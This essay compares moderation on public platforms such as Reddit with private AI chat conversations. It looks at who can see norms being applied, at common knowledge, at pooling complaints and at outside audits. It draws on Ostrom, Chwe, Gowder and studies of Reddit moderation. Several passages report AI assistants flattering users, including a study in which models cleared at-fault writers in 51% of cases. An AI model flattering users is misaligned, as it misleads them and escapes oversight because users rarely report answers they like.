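# Private AI conversations and public platform spaces: what communities can see, compare and contest

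## Who can see what on a platform and in an AI chat

Online platforms and AI companies both set rules for what appears on people's screens. A platform such as Reddit or Facebook applies its rules mostly to posts that other people can read, so its users can see how it applies them. *Behaviour norms* are standards for how an AI system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude should respond, whether a company has written them down or users simply expect them. These norms apply mostly in one user's conversations with the system, which other users can't see. How well users can hold an AI company to its norms depends a good deal on who can see what.

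On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. If a moderator removes a post, readers who were following the thread can see that it is gone. If the moderator names the rule that applied, they can check it against the post they remember and against earlier posts that stayed up. If the poster complains in the forum, others can take her side or say the removal was deserved. Moderators sometimes remove posts quietly and give no reason, so readers can't always make these checks.

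Now suppose she takes the same quarrel to an AI assistant, and it tells her she did nothing wrong. Only she sees the answer. She can't tell whether it came from a written norm, a flaw in the training or chance, and nobody else knows there is anything to check. She could press a thumbs-down button or write to the company, but no other user would see her complaint. A refusal might have annoyed her enough to complain, but she probably won't object to the answer she hoped for.

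Flattery of this kind does happen. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from that forum, all from writers whom readers had voted at fault. On average, the models' answers cleared the writer in 51% of cases. Another language model graded the answers. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for current assistants. The researchers could make this comparison because the forum's verdicts were public and they generated the AI answers themselves. Outsiders could not do the same with people's real AI conversations unless users shared them.

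### What the disanalogy is

Public platforms and AI chats differ in whether outsiders can see norms being applied, and this difference would remain even if every AI company published every norm it uses. A *public thread* is an exchange on a platform that people outside the exchange can read, so they can see a decision, the material it concerned and the reaction to it. A *private conversation* is an exchange between one user and an AI system, which other users can't see unless that user shares it. Public threads also create *common knowledge*, which is something everyone in a group knows and knows that the others know. A regular who reads a removal notice can assume that the other regulars read it too. Even if ten thousand people receive the same private answer, it doesn't become common knowledge, because none of them can see that the others received it.

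People who worry about this difference are usually concerned about monitoring, precedent or contestation. It helps to treat these separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

*Monitoring* means noticing when behaviour departs from a norm. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues observe in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* that complaints about harmful advertisements have historically come more from concerned third parties than from the people harmed. A financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher an ad that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. Once advertisers target individuals, the adviser and the teacher may never see those ads. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI chats, since the person asking for advice is seldom the one best placed to recognise that it is bad.

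AI companies also lack a signal that platforms use to catch misinformation. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team, says platform staff learned to spot it from the speed and pattern of resharing. One-to-one chats have no resharing to track, though companies can still look for patterns across accounts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports* that researchers have some view of harmful content on social media because much of it is public, but are "completely in the dark" about generative AI.

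Narayanan and Kapoor wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and the phrase now seems too strong. People outside a company can conduct an *outside audit* by querying a system repeatedly and analysing its answers. Companies can also publish *aggregate analysis*, which summarises many conversations by topic or behaviour without publishing any single one. Either might reveal that an assistant flatters its users, but neither gives a user a past decision to cite.

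A *precedent* is a past decision that people can find and cite when a similar case arises. A poster on a forum can link to a similar post that moderators left alone and ask what the difference was. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) treats moderation as a practice of community governance that involves more than applying a text, and mentions several moderators deliberating over an edge case. An AI chat has little that corresponds to this. As Forum AI puts it, there is no post to take down, only a response under construction. A refusal one day doesn't settle how a similar request will be handled the next, and if a user saves a screenshot of the refusal, other users will struggle to verify it.

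*Contestation* means publicly challenging a norm or its application, together with others, to change it. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that current systems give users few ways to describe a harm or dispute what the system assumes about them. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), users of AI companions (chatbots for friendship or romance) similarly reported that companies kept control over safety systems and recourse, while users lived with the results. One user suspected that talk of user safety was cover for cutting costs. That user may have been right, but it is hard for users to contest a decision when they have to guess the reasons for it.

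Users do, however, share their complaints outside the chat. The University of Chicago's *Content Warning Label* describes a study of more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI tools. Fiction writers complained of blocks on violence in historical stories, and one user had become "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings". Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health* recounts how many users posted about their distress when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Complaints like these depend on *pooling*, which means bringing separate private experiences together so that a pattern becomes visible. Experiences of losing GPT-4o were very easy to pool because the loss had a name and a date, which a slow drift towards flattery lacks.

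### One model, many users, different answers

Around 50% of American adults use chatbots, 25% use them almost daily, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support. These figures come from a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS).

A single model, or a small family of models, typically serves all of an assistant's users, so one change in training can reach everybody. In that respect an assistant is more uniform than a platform, where many moderators interpret the same rule in their own ways. But the model generates text by drawing on probabilities, so the same question can get a different reply on the second try, and JCOTS notes that even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given prompt. Companies also keep changing the product. A chatbot in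 2024 could perform very differently from the same chatbot in 2022, so a fair complaint can go out of date before anyone has investigated it.

*Personalisation*, which changes an AI system's responses according to a user's history, stored memory or settings, adds to the variety. *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes the core model from the app around it. The app can store pieces of past conversations in mathematical form and look up those that seem relevant to a new prompt, so two people may use the same model with different stored memories. Cha contrasts personalised generative systems with older recommendation systems, which select from a fixed set of items, so a tester can probe them with repeatable inputs. Personalisation changes the range of answers a generative system might give, so an auditor faces what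 she calls a "family of behaviors" instead of one stable behaviour.

If two users compare their AI chats and find that only one of them got a refusal, the cause could be chance, an update between the two chats, a detail in one user's stored memory, or a norm that actually treats them differently. Two readers of a public thread may disagree about whether a moderator was fair, but they can usually assume they are looking at the same decision.

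### Private from whom?

An AI conversation is usually much more private from other users than from the company that runs the chatbot. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) use the communication scholar Philipp Masur's terms *horizontal* privacy, meaning privacy from peers, and *vertical* privacy, meaning privacy from institutions. They also point out that someone who confides in a friend over a social network deals with the friend and the network separately, while someone who confides in a companion chatbot deals with the companion and the company through the same channel.

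Vertical privacy is weak in AI chats. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the terms of five major assistants and found that every provider reserves the right for humans to read conversations. Other firms may be involved too. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbots and found third-party analytics services on 17 of them and advertising services on 12.

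The disanalogy depends on horizontal privacy, meaning privacy between users. A company's staff could read every conversation, and users would still know no more about how the assistant treats other people. *Digital Dirty Laundry* (2026) makes the related argument that the insight from what people disclose to chatbots goes mainly to the corporations that control the data and is largely unavailable to independent researchers and the public.

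Horizontal privacy is also incomplete. People who share an account can read one another's chat histories, and *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reports that some users edit their prompts or delete histories because they expect others to read them. According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), researchers discovered in August 2025 that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, described Meta AI users who published medical and financial conversations to a public feed without realising it. These leaks hurt the people exposed and do little for monitoring, because the few chats that become public do so by accident and have no connection to any disputed norm.

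### Five settings compared

Platforms carry private messages and targeted advertisements that most users never see, and some AI assistants answer in public, as Grok does on X. The table shows who can usually see what in each setting, though this varies by product and country.

| Setting | Other users can see | The company can see | Researchers can see | Regulators can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public thread | The posts and replies, and often the gap that a removal leaves | The thread, removed posts and user reports | Public posts, in bulk where the platform offers a data service | Public posts; in the EU, also information on what platforms remove and why |
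| Private message or closed group | Only what participants or members can see | Usually the content, unless end-to-end encryption prevents it | What members agree to share | What members report or a legal demand produces |
| Individually targeted advertisement | Their own ads, without knowing who else got them | The ad, the targeting and the delivery | Ads in a public repository, where one exists, often with limited detail on audiences | Complaints, results from test accounts, and data the company must hand over |
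| Private AI conversation | Nothing, unless the user shares the chat or the account | The conversation, within its own retention and review terms | Answers to their own test queries, chats that users donate, and whatever the company publishes | Complaints, incident reports where the law requires them, and answers to formal inquiries |
| AI reply in a public thread | The reply and usually the post that prompted it | The exchange, plus the system's instructions and settings | Public replies, subject to the platform's data access | The same public replies, and whatever platform law adds |

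The row for private AI conversations most resembles the one for targeted advertising. In both, only the company can compare what different people received. Milano and colleagues described how the UK's advertising regulator used test accounts posing as children to find out which ads a child would see. An outside audit of a chatbot works on the same principle. Milano and colleagues' account predates the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms.

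Law explains part of the difference in the last two columns. European rules require platforms to reveal which posts they take down and why, according to Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media's Tribulations*. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, noted that the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms share data with researchers, and asked whether AI companies should likewise report how often they reject prompts and why. How far the Act applies to chatbots is less settled. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, treat chatbots that work like search engines as a new difficulty for this kind of scrutiny. In the United States, Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, was still asking state legislatures for independent audits, researcher access and a clear way to file complaints.

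This gap in access affects routine research. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay with chatbots, the team collected Reddit posts through Reddit's service for researchers. Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, had no equivalent, so the team restricted itself to bots that anyone could open without an account.

Public discussion of private chats can move to spaces that outsiders can't see. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), who had relationships with AI companions, tended to prefer invite-only forums to Reddit because they feared harassment. They could still pool their experiences with other members, but an outsider would miss any pattern in them.

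An AI reply can still be hard to contest when it appears in a public thread. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that many platforms treat AI-generated posts as ordinary user content and hold the person who posted them responsible. Users can appeal a post's removal under those rules, but an appeal is poorly suited to disputing how the AI system answered.

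## Why it matters that people see the same thing

The main arguments for letting people see the same thing come from work on irrigation canals, political protest and the law, and most predate AI assistants. They give different reasons to expect problems when conversations are private, and some apply to AI better than others.

### Watching the next farmer's turn

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had shared pastures, fishing grounds and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. She found that members policed one another or appointed guards who answered to them. Scholars had usually assumed that members wouldn't police one another, because whoever confronts a cheat takes on the trouble alone while everyone shares the benefit.

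Part of her explanation is that the rules often let people watch each other with almost no extra effort. Where farmers take turns with the water, the farmer whose turn is ending would like to continue past it, and the next farmer, waiting nearby, would like to start early. Each deters the other by being there. In the Philippines, a federation of nine irrigation societies rebuilt its dam at least once a year because the river kept destroying it. Each work team had its own section, so every team could see how the others were getting on.

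Watching also lets members learn whether others are following a rule. On Ostrom's account, people will generally comply as long as most others do, and nobody wants to be the only one who complies. A farmer who looks along the canal and finds no cheating learns that she can safely keep complying.

When someone asks an AI assistant about a quarrel, the person they quarrelled with has the best reason to object to a flattering answer but isn't in the conversation. If they posted about the quarrel on r/AmITheAsshole instead, the other person might come across the thread, and a stranger might take that person's side.

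The analogy is limited because Ostrom's farmers mostly watched one another, whereas AI users want to watch a company and its model. The guards on the Spanish canals are a better comparison. They kept part of the fines, which gave them a reason to be diligent, and the farmers watched them and could easily dismiss them. AI users can't dismiss a company's safety staff and rarely see what they do. Ostrom's communities were also stable, with members who expected their grandchildren to inherit the same land. Because she chose cases that had endured, her evidence shows that members can monitor a shared system well, but not how often they fail. She herself called her list of principles "still quite speculative".

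### Seeing everything and still missing it

An AI company can usually read its users' conversations, but it may not understand them well enough to do the farmers' watching for them. In *The Networked Leviathan* (2023), Paul Gowder, a law professor and political scientist who has consulted for Facebook, separates observing behaviour from being able to interpret it. A platform can inspect nearly everything that passes through its servers, apart from messages with end-to-end encryption. But whether a word is a slur or a friendly greeting depends on who is talking to whom, and the people involved usually know that better than the platform does.

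In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger in Myanmar warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, and warned Muslims of the reverse. Local organisations traced at least three violent incidents to the messages. Facebook's software for detecting hate speech couldn't read the text encoding people were using, and local groups knew of no Burmese-speaking staff they could contact. Messenger is a private channel, so the case isn't a simple contrast between public and private. But people were passing on the same message, which presumably made it easier for local groups to recognise a pattern. An AI assistant, by contrast, can give many people the same bad advice in different words, and they have no particular reason to pass it on.

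Knowledge also has to reach someone who will act on it. Civil society groups had warned Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar for years. Gowder suggests that their complaints may not have reached anyone with power, or that the groups could not make the company pay attention. *Platform Democracy Now!*, a later chapter of the book, describes a similar problem in the Philippines. A journalist reported in 2014 that many of Facebook's moderators worked there for subcontractors. Two years later Rodrigo Duterte turned the platform against his political opponents, and Facebook was apparently taken by surprise. The moderators knew the local politics but had no way to tell headquarters.

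Gowder borrows part of his answer from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A town that badly needs tyres will offer more for them, and producers will respond to the price without any planner knowing about the town. Buyers in Hayek's market have a reason to use what they know, and using it changes the result. A thumbs-down button gives AI users very little reason to share what they know and very little influence over the result. Gowder proposes paying randomly selected groups of ordinary people to help govern platforms, with access to internal company information and some control over decisions. An AI company could try something similar without making anyone's conversations public, although the group's members would need to see at least some of them.

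Part of Gowder's argument about platforms is probably weaker for AI chats. Users often explain their circumstances to an assistant at length, and current language models can read many languages that Facebook's tools couldn't handle in 2017. But an AI company still can't tell from a transcript whether a user's story was true, or what happened after she took the advice.

### Like cases and unlike ones

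An old legal principle holds that judges should treat like cases alike. People need to see the cases to check whether judges have done so. The text of the rule isn't enough, because people who disagree about a decision often accept the rule but disagree about whether a difference between two cases matters.

Gowder mentions that Facebook removed posts as hate speech when LGBT users were reclaiming slurs used against them. Someone who knew only the rule and the number of removals would have found nothing wrong, since the same word led to the same outcome. The users complained that their posts were different from attacks using the same words, and an outsider could hardly judge that complaint without reading the posts.

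Access to past cases also puts pressure on whoever decides the next one. A judge who expects a lawyer to bring up last month's ruling has a reason to explain why this month's is different. An AI user seldom has an earlier answer to cite. Even if she had one, the company could reply that nobody decided to refuse her request and that the model made a mistake.

If a model makes mistakes at random, a statistic may reveal unfair treatment better than any pair of cases. Suppose an assistant refuses 3% of questions about medication when the user writes in fluent English and 6% when the user doesn't. Two users comparing transcripts would almost never discover this, but someone who counted thousands of refusals would. The count wouldn't show whether the questions were alike in the ways that matter, so somebody would still have to read a sample of them, though not everyone would need to. When a court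 seals its files, for example, the lawyers and appeal judges can still compare cases.

### Knowing that others know

Users who want to contest a norm together need to know about one another as well as about the norm. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, analyses coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do. Someone might join a protest if thousands are going but stay at home if she expects to be one of ten. Telling her about the protest isn't enough, because the others are making the same calculation, so the plan has to be common knowledge among them.

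One of his examples is Egyptian bread. The price of a loaf stayed the same for nearly thirty years, and when President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977 there were major riots. Later the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each buyer could notice that her own loaf had changed, but she couldn't tell how many other people had noticed.

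For an AI company, announcing a new norm is somewhat like raising the price of bread, while quietly retraining its model is more like shrinking the loaf. Bread buyers were better placed than AI users to notice such a change, because they could have put two loaves side by side. Two people who asked an assistant about different quarrels can't compare its answers so easily.

Chwe gives another example from the 1996 Republican primary. Callers working for Bob Dole's campaign telephoned more than ten thousand voters in Iowa and attacked a rival's tax plan. The campaign defended the calls by saying they matched its television commercials. Chwe points out that someone who sees a commercial knows other people are seeing it too, whereas someone who gets a call has little idea whether anyone else was called. That would be true even if the commercial reached fewer people than the calls. Private AI answers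 are like the calls in this respect.

Chwe also shows how not knowing what others know can stop people who all want to act. In one example, four people stand at the corners of a square, and each is willing to act if at least three act in total. Each has told her two neighbours that she is willing, so each knows of three willing people, including herself. But she doesn't know what her neighbours have heard from the person in the opposite corner. If that person were unwilling, each neighbour would know of only two willing people and would stay at home. She therefore can't rely on her neighbours to act, and because all four are in the same position, nobody does.

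If three of the people instead all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of them, there are still four links, but each of the three now knows what the other two know, and all three act. In a formal model of the same problem, Chwe finds that such groups, called cliques, form the common knowledge sufficient for collective action. If he is right, a small forum whose members all read one another's posts may organise more easily than a much larger number of people who have each complained to a friend.

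People can also be badly wrong about what others think. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed most white people in their area did. AI users who dislike a norm might likewise assume everyone else is happy with it.

Still, a user can challenge an AI company alone by suing, complaining to a regulator or cancelling her subscription. When users do need to act together, one well-publicised fact may be enough for them to coordinate. Chwe makes a related point about the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison with separate cells around a central tower. The inmates can't see one another, but each can tell from the building that all the others are under the same watch. AI users similarly know that millions of people use the same assistant. If a newspaper reports a fault in it, readers can assume that many other users have read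 about it too, even though they haven't seen one another's chats.

Publicity also doesn't guarantee that people will act. Gowder describes how Facebook let its users vote on its rules in 2009, with the result binding only if 30% took part. Fewer than 1% did. In 2012 the company held a vote on whether to end these votes. A huge majority of those who took part wanted to keep them, but turnout again fell short, and Facebook ended them. The question was public, but few users thought it worth their time, and some of the notifications had gone to spam folders.

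### An invented example: one thread and a million chats

Private conversations lose information because fewer people are there to report a problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a moderator breaks a forum's rules in a thread with 200 readers, and each reader independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If an assistant breaks a norm in a private conversation and its one user is just as likely to report it, the chance of a report is 1%.

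That loss may be smaller than it seems, because an assistant has a great many conversations and a fault that comes from its training will probably recur. Suppose a million conversations take place in a week, the assistant breaks the norm in 0.8% of them, and users again report 1% of the breaches. That makes 8,000 breaches and about 80 reports. People are reporting the fault, but their reports are mixed in with the 1,000 complaints about everything else that arrive in a normal week.

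If the routine complaints are independent of one another, their weekly number typically strays from its average by about √1,000, or 32, which is one standard deviation. Eighty extra reports are about 2.5 standard deviations, so an analyst who saw every complaint would have good reason to look closer. An analyst who saw a random 1% of the complaints would expect 10 routine ones, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and 0.8 reports of the breach. Those 0.8 reports are only 0.25 standard deviations, so she would have no reason to suspect anything.

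The table gives these two cases and three variations. The signal is the number of breach reports divided by the standard deviation of the routine complaints.

| What the analyst has | Breach reports | Routine complaints | Standard deviation | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 80 | 1,000 | 32 | 2.5 |
| A tenth of the complaints | 8 | 100 | 10 | 0.8 |
| A hundredth of the complaints | 0.8 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
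| All complaints, sorted by subject | 80 | 100 on the same subject | 10 | 8 |
| All complaints, but users report only 0.1% of breaches | 8 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.25 |

In the first three rows, the users and the assistant behave the same way, and only the share of complaints the analyst sees changes. Much of the loss therefore comes from complaints not being pooled. A company that holds all the complaints could find the fault even if no user sees another user's chat. That helps the public only if the company looks for the fault and tells people about it, or lets someone else collect the complaints.

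Some researchers want to build such collections. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) treats people's reports as evidence about a whole system. It notes that most earlier work on individual experience in machine-learning fairness focused on changing the outcome for one person, and that the EU's AI Act allows for individual reports of harm.

The paper discusses sequential hypothesis tests, which researchers have used to monitor vaccines and medical devices. These tests let an analyst check again whenever new reports arrive while limiting false alarms. In the invented example, routine complaints alone would produce a signal of 2.5 about once in 175 weeks. An analyst who tracked 50 kinds of complaint separately would get a false alarm of that size every three or four weeks.

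*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) also raises the question of what result should trigger action. The people running a reporting system can look for one specific harm or watch for whatever trends emerge. The fourth row of the table suggests why this choice matters. Sorting complaints by subject makes the fault very easy to see, but an analyst can only sort them this way if she has thought of the right subject. In SCRIBE, a medical example from the paper, the analysis instead groups clinicians' recent feedback after it arrives, to find errors that might affect patients.

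The arithmetic also assumes that people act independently, and often they don't. The 200 readers of a thread may share a blind spot. Suppose that half of the breaches bother nobody on the forum, while each reader has a 2% chance of reporting any one of the others. Each reader's average chance of reporting a breach is still 1%, but the chance that a given breach gets at least one report falls from 87% to about 49%. Readers may also keep quiet because they expect someone else to speak up. If that cuts each reader's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report is only 18%.

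Routine complaints can bunch together too, if an outage or a news story prompts hundreds of them in one week. If that raised the standard deviation from 32 to 100, the same 80 reports would be a signal of only 0.8 standard deviations. Collecting more complaints wouldn't help much, because the same event would affect those as well. Dependence between reports can also help users, as when one person's post about a bad answer leads others to check their own chats.

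In a thread, a single report may be enough to make a convincing case because other readers can check it, while private chats require many reports. The numbers don't include this advantage of threads.

### When the user is the only judge

Users may report far fewer than 1% of the breaches they enjoy, such as flattery. The last row of the table assumes they report only one in a thousand. An analyst who sees every complaint then gets the same weak signal as one who sees a hundredth of the complaints at the 1% rate, because pooling can't recover reports that users never made.

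Complaints could even mislead the company. If it noticed the flattery and made the assistant more candid, users who liked the old answers might complain. An analyst who only counted complaints would then conclude that the candid version was faulty.

A user may also fail to report a breach because she has nothing to compare the assistant's response with. If an assistant summarises her employment contract and leaves out an important clause, she may need to know some employment law to notice. If it refuses to answer a question about her medication, she may assume it refuses everyone. A public thread has readers with different knowledge. Suppose only one person in a hundred would notice the missing clause. By the same arithmetic as before, a thread with 200 randomly chosen readers has an 87% chance of including someone who would. In a private chat, the only reader is the user, who probably asked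 because she didn't know.

Users can often judge their own conversations well. A user knows what she meant by her question and whether the advice worked, while strangers on a forum may condemn her without knowing all the facts. Users can also recognise flattery, as they did when a 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter them too much. Their judgement is likely to be least reliable when a breach is pleasant, mild and slow to develop.

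### "Anyone can query it"

A powerful objection to all this is that outsiders can test an AI model more thoroughly than they can test human moderators. A forum may have dozens of moderators, and no outsider can ask one of them to decide the same case a thousand times. She would remember the case, get tired and become suspicious. An AI company serves its users with one model, or a small family of them, and anyone with an account can question it. A tester can ask the same question a thousand times, then change one word and do it again. She can publish the questions and answers so that sceptics can repeat the test.

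On this view, it hardly matters that conversations are private, because people can test how the assistant behaves without seeing anyone's chats. This gives critics a better way to check the assistant than any forum offers its own critics. A tester doesn't need to wait for a complaint, so she can find breaches that users like and wouldn't report. She can also create comparable cases instead of searching for them, for example by giving the assistant two accounts of a quarrel that differ only in the writer's sex. If the assistant breaks a norm in 0.8% of answers, about 375 suitable questions give her a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach.

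The objection is largely right about simple questions asked from a new account. It is weaker when users receive different answers from the ones a tester can get. This could happen because of personalisation, since a tester's new account has no history. Testers could investigate how much this matters by giving accounts invented histories and comparing the answers, but they would have to guess which histories affect the answers.

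Long conversations are harder to reproduce. An assistant may give sound advice at first and drift into agreeing with the user after an hour. Testers can't write the questions in advance, because what a user says next depends on the last answer. If a user might plausibly reply in three ways at each of ten turns, there are 59,049 possible conversations. Whether assistants behave worse in long conversations is an empirical question. A few dozen long tests should reveal a strong drift that happens in most conversations, but testers may never find one that depends on a rare sequence of remarks.

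Chance variation is a weaker reply to the objection, because a tester can ask the same question many times and report how often each answer appears. It is a bigger problem for a user who wants to contest one answer, because the company can call that answer a fluke and she can't show otherwise from a single chat.

Unannounced product updates can spoil even a careful test. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an update has halved the rate of breaches from 0.8% to 0.4%. By ordinary statistical standards, she would need roughly 6,000 answers from each version. If she didn't collect the first 6,000 before the update, she may be unable to get them afterwards. Regular testing can show how often an assistant's behaviour changes, but the company decides whether outsiders can go back to an old version. It could announce its updates and keep earlier versions available for testing.

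Even with more testing, a tester still has to know what to ask. The number of possible questions is practically unlimited, so she will usually start with a fault that somebody already suspects, often because a user found an answer odd and told other people. If users don't notice a fault, or don't tell anyone, the tester may never think to look for it.

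## What studies of public communities show about visible rules and enforcement

If the arguments for letting people see the same thing are right, visible rules and enforcement should change how people behave. Researchers have tested parts of this on Reddit, where volunteer moderators enforce each forum's rules, partly in public. Some findings concern people whose posts moderators removed, and others concern onlookers. Only the effects on onlookers disappear in a private AI conversation, because the assistant can still correct the user.

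### A note at the top of the thread

The best evidence that visible rules matter comes from a randomised experiment on r/science, a forum with more than 13 million subscribers at the time. Matias (2019) ran it with the forum's moderators and reported it in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*. For 29 days in 2016, software put a note at the top of some discussions and not others. The note listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators as 1,200. The moderators hid from themselves which discussions had the note, which was important because they also decided which comments broke the rules.

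The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. In his own summary, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2016), Matias reports that the note increased newcomers' comments by 70% on average and made a newcomer's comment about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* gives that likelihood as 52.5% without the note, so it was about 61% with it.

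The note may still have made more work for the moderators. In threads without it, about 48 of every 100 newcomer comments broke the rules. If both averages hold together, there would be 170 newcomer comments with the note for every 100 without it, and about 66 of the 170 would break the rules. The number of acceptable comments would roughly double, to about 104.

Matias's software could only observe people who commented, so he couldn't tell whether the note changed how people wrote or which people chose to write. The experiment also doesn't show that the note worked because it was public, since no group of newcomers received it in a private message. Everyone who opened the thread could see the note, so newcomers could assume that other people knew the rules too, but a private message might have worked just as well.

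Two experiments with simulated platforms offer inconclusive evidence on this. In the first, *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people a simulated social media feed. People saw a message as they entered, and some of the seven messages described what other people do or approve of. None of them significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. These participants were reacting to simulated posts, whereas the newcomers to r/science were writing comments that real moderators might remove.

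Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *Key to Kindness*, had more success with a phone keyboard that warned people when software classified their draft message as toxic. They tested it with 575 people on imitations of Twitter and WhatsApp. The warnings reduced toxicity on both, whether they appeared during typing or after the person pressed "send", and with or without a 30-second delay. So people can respond to a norm without a public audience. An AI company could similarly remind its users of a rule, but users couldn't tell from the reminder whether the company was following its own rules.

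### The person whose post is removed

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. When a moderator removes a comment, a notice saying so appears in its place, and the moderator usually replies with the reason and explains how to appeal.

People can easily overestimate what removing a comment achieves, because someone who writes her worst comment of the month in anger will probably calm down afterwards whether or not a moderator steps in. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) found in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* that people's rule-breaking tended to rise in the comments before a removal, which fits this pattern.

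The researchers used delays in moderation to separate the effect of a removal from the effect of calming down over time. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some people posted again after breaking a rule but before facing any consequence. The researchers compared each person's last comment before the removal with their first comment after it. They then matched that person with someone whose removal came slightly later, and checked how the second person's comments changed over the same period. If both improved equally, the passing of time would explain the improvement.

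The researchers found 775 matched cases in which people went on to post in other threads, and 1,139 in which they kept posting in the same one. In both settings, people broke the rules less often immediately after a removal, while the people they were matched with showed no similar fall. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers plot the rates without giving the figures. They couldn't show that removals reduced swearing or led people to write better comments.

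The method captures only short-term effects, because it compares one comment before the removal with one after. It also leaves out people who quit the forum, and people quit at somewhat higher rates after a removal. The researchers call their work exploratory, and r/changemyview is an unusually well-run forum.

Explanations may help too. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined what Reddit users did after moderators explained a removal. According to a later summary in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023), people who got explanations had fewer posts removed afterwards but also posted less. In a survey of moderated users that Jhaver and others published in 2019, people who had read the forum's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair and to say they would post again. The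 two findings are compatible, since someone can come back and post less often, but the survey relies on what people said about themselves.

The largest of these studies, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), examined who sent nearly 11.8 million notices explaining removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Bots sent most of them. The rest came from moderators' personal accounts or from an account shared by a team of moderators.

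Zhou and colleagues gave each person a score between 0 and 1 for "self-censorship", meaning a steep fall in posting after the removal. A fall to about a sixth of the earlier level would score 0.5. Compared with notices from a bot, the average score was 0.072 higher after notices from a personal account and 0.085 higher after notices from a team account. Compliance, which they defined as neither withdrawing nor repeatedly breaking the rules, was highest after notices from bots. It was 0.045 lower after notices from personal accounts and 0.078 lower after notices from team accounts.

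Self-censorship also varied with the reason for the removal, averaging 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content and 0.081 after removals for bad formatting. Someone whose posting hadn't changed would score about 0.065 on the researchers' formula, so formatting removals seem to have had very little effect. Longer explanations weren't always better, since they were associated with more repeat offences after removals for harmful content.

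People may take a bot's notice less personally, as the researchers suggest, but the bots also mostly handled a different kind of case. More than half of their notices concerned matters such as a new account or too few Reddit points, which are weak evidence of how someone behaves. The gap between bots and humans remained when the researchers looked at each kind of violation separately, but human moderators may still have handled the harder cases of each kind. The researchers can't rule this out because nobody assigned the notices at random.

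Much of this could carry over to a private AI conversation. An assistant that refuses a request can explain why on the spot, and nobody else needs to see the explanation. It is less clear how much of the removals' effect on r/changemyview came from their being public warnings, because the researchers had no private removals to compare them with.

### The people who look on

Jhaver, Rathi and Saha tested whether explaining a post's removal to the person who wrote it affects others in the thread. They collected the public explanations that moderators gave in June 2022 on two large forums, 257 on r/AskReddit and 379 on r/science. Onlookers were people who had commented in those threads, excluding those whose posts were removed. The researchers compared nearly 5,000 onlookers on each forum with users who had similar histories but hadn't commented in any such thread.

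Over the next six months, the onlookers posted more often than the comparison group. The difference in posting frequency was 0.453 on r/AskReddit, which the researchers read as roughly one extra post for 45% of people, and only 0.025 on r/science. Comments also rose as a share of everything the onlookers posted, by about 19 percentage points on r/AskReddit and 22 on r/science. But moderators removed their later posts at almost exactly the same rate as the comparison group's, so by this measure they didn't follow the rules any better. They may have learned the one rule they saw a moderator enforce and kept breaking others, but the study couldn't detect this because it counted all removals together.

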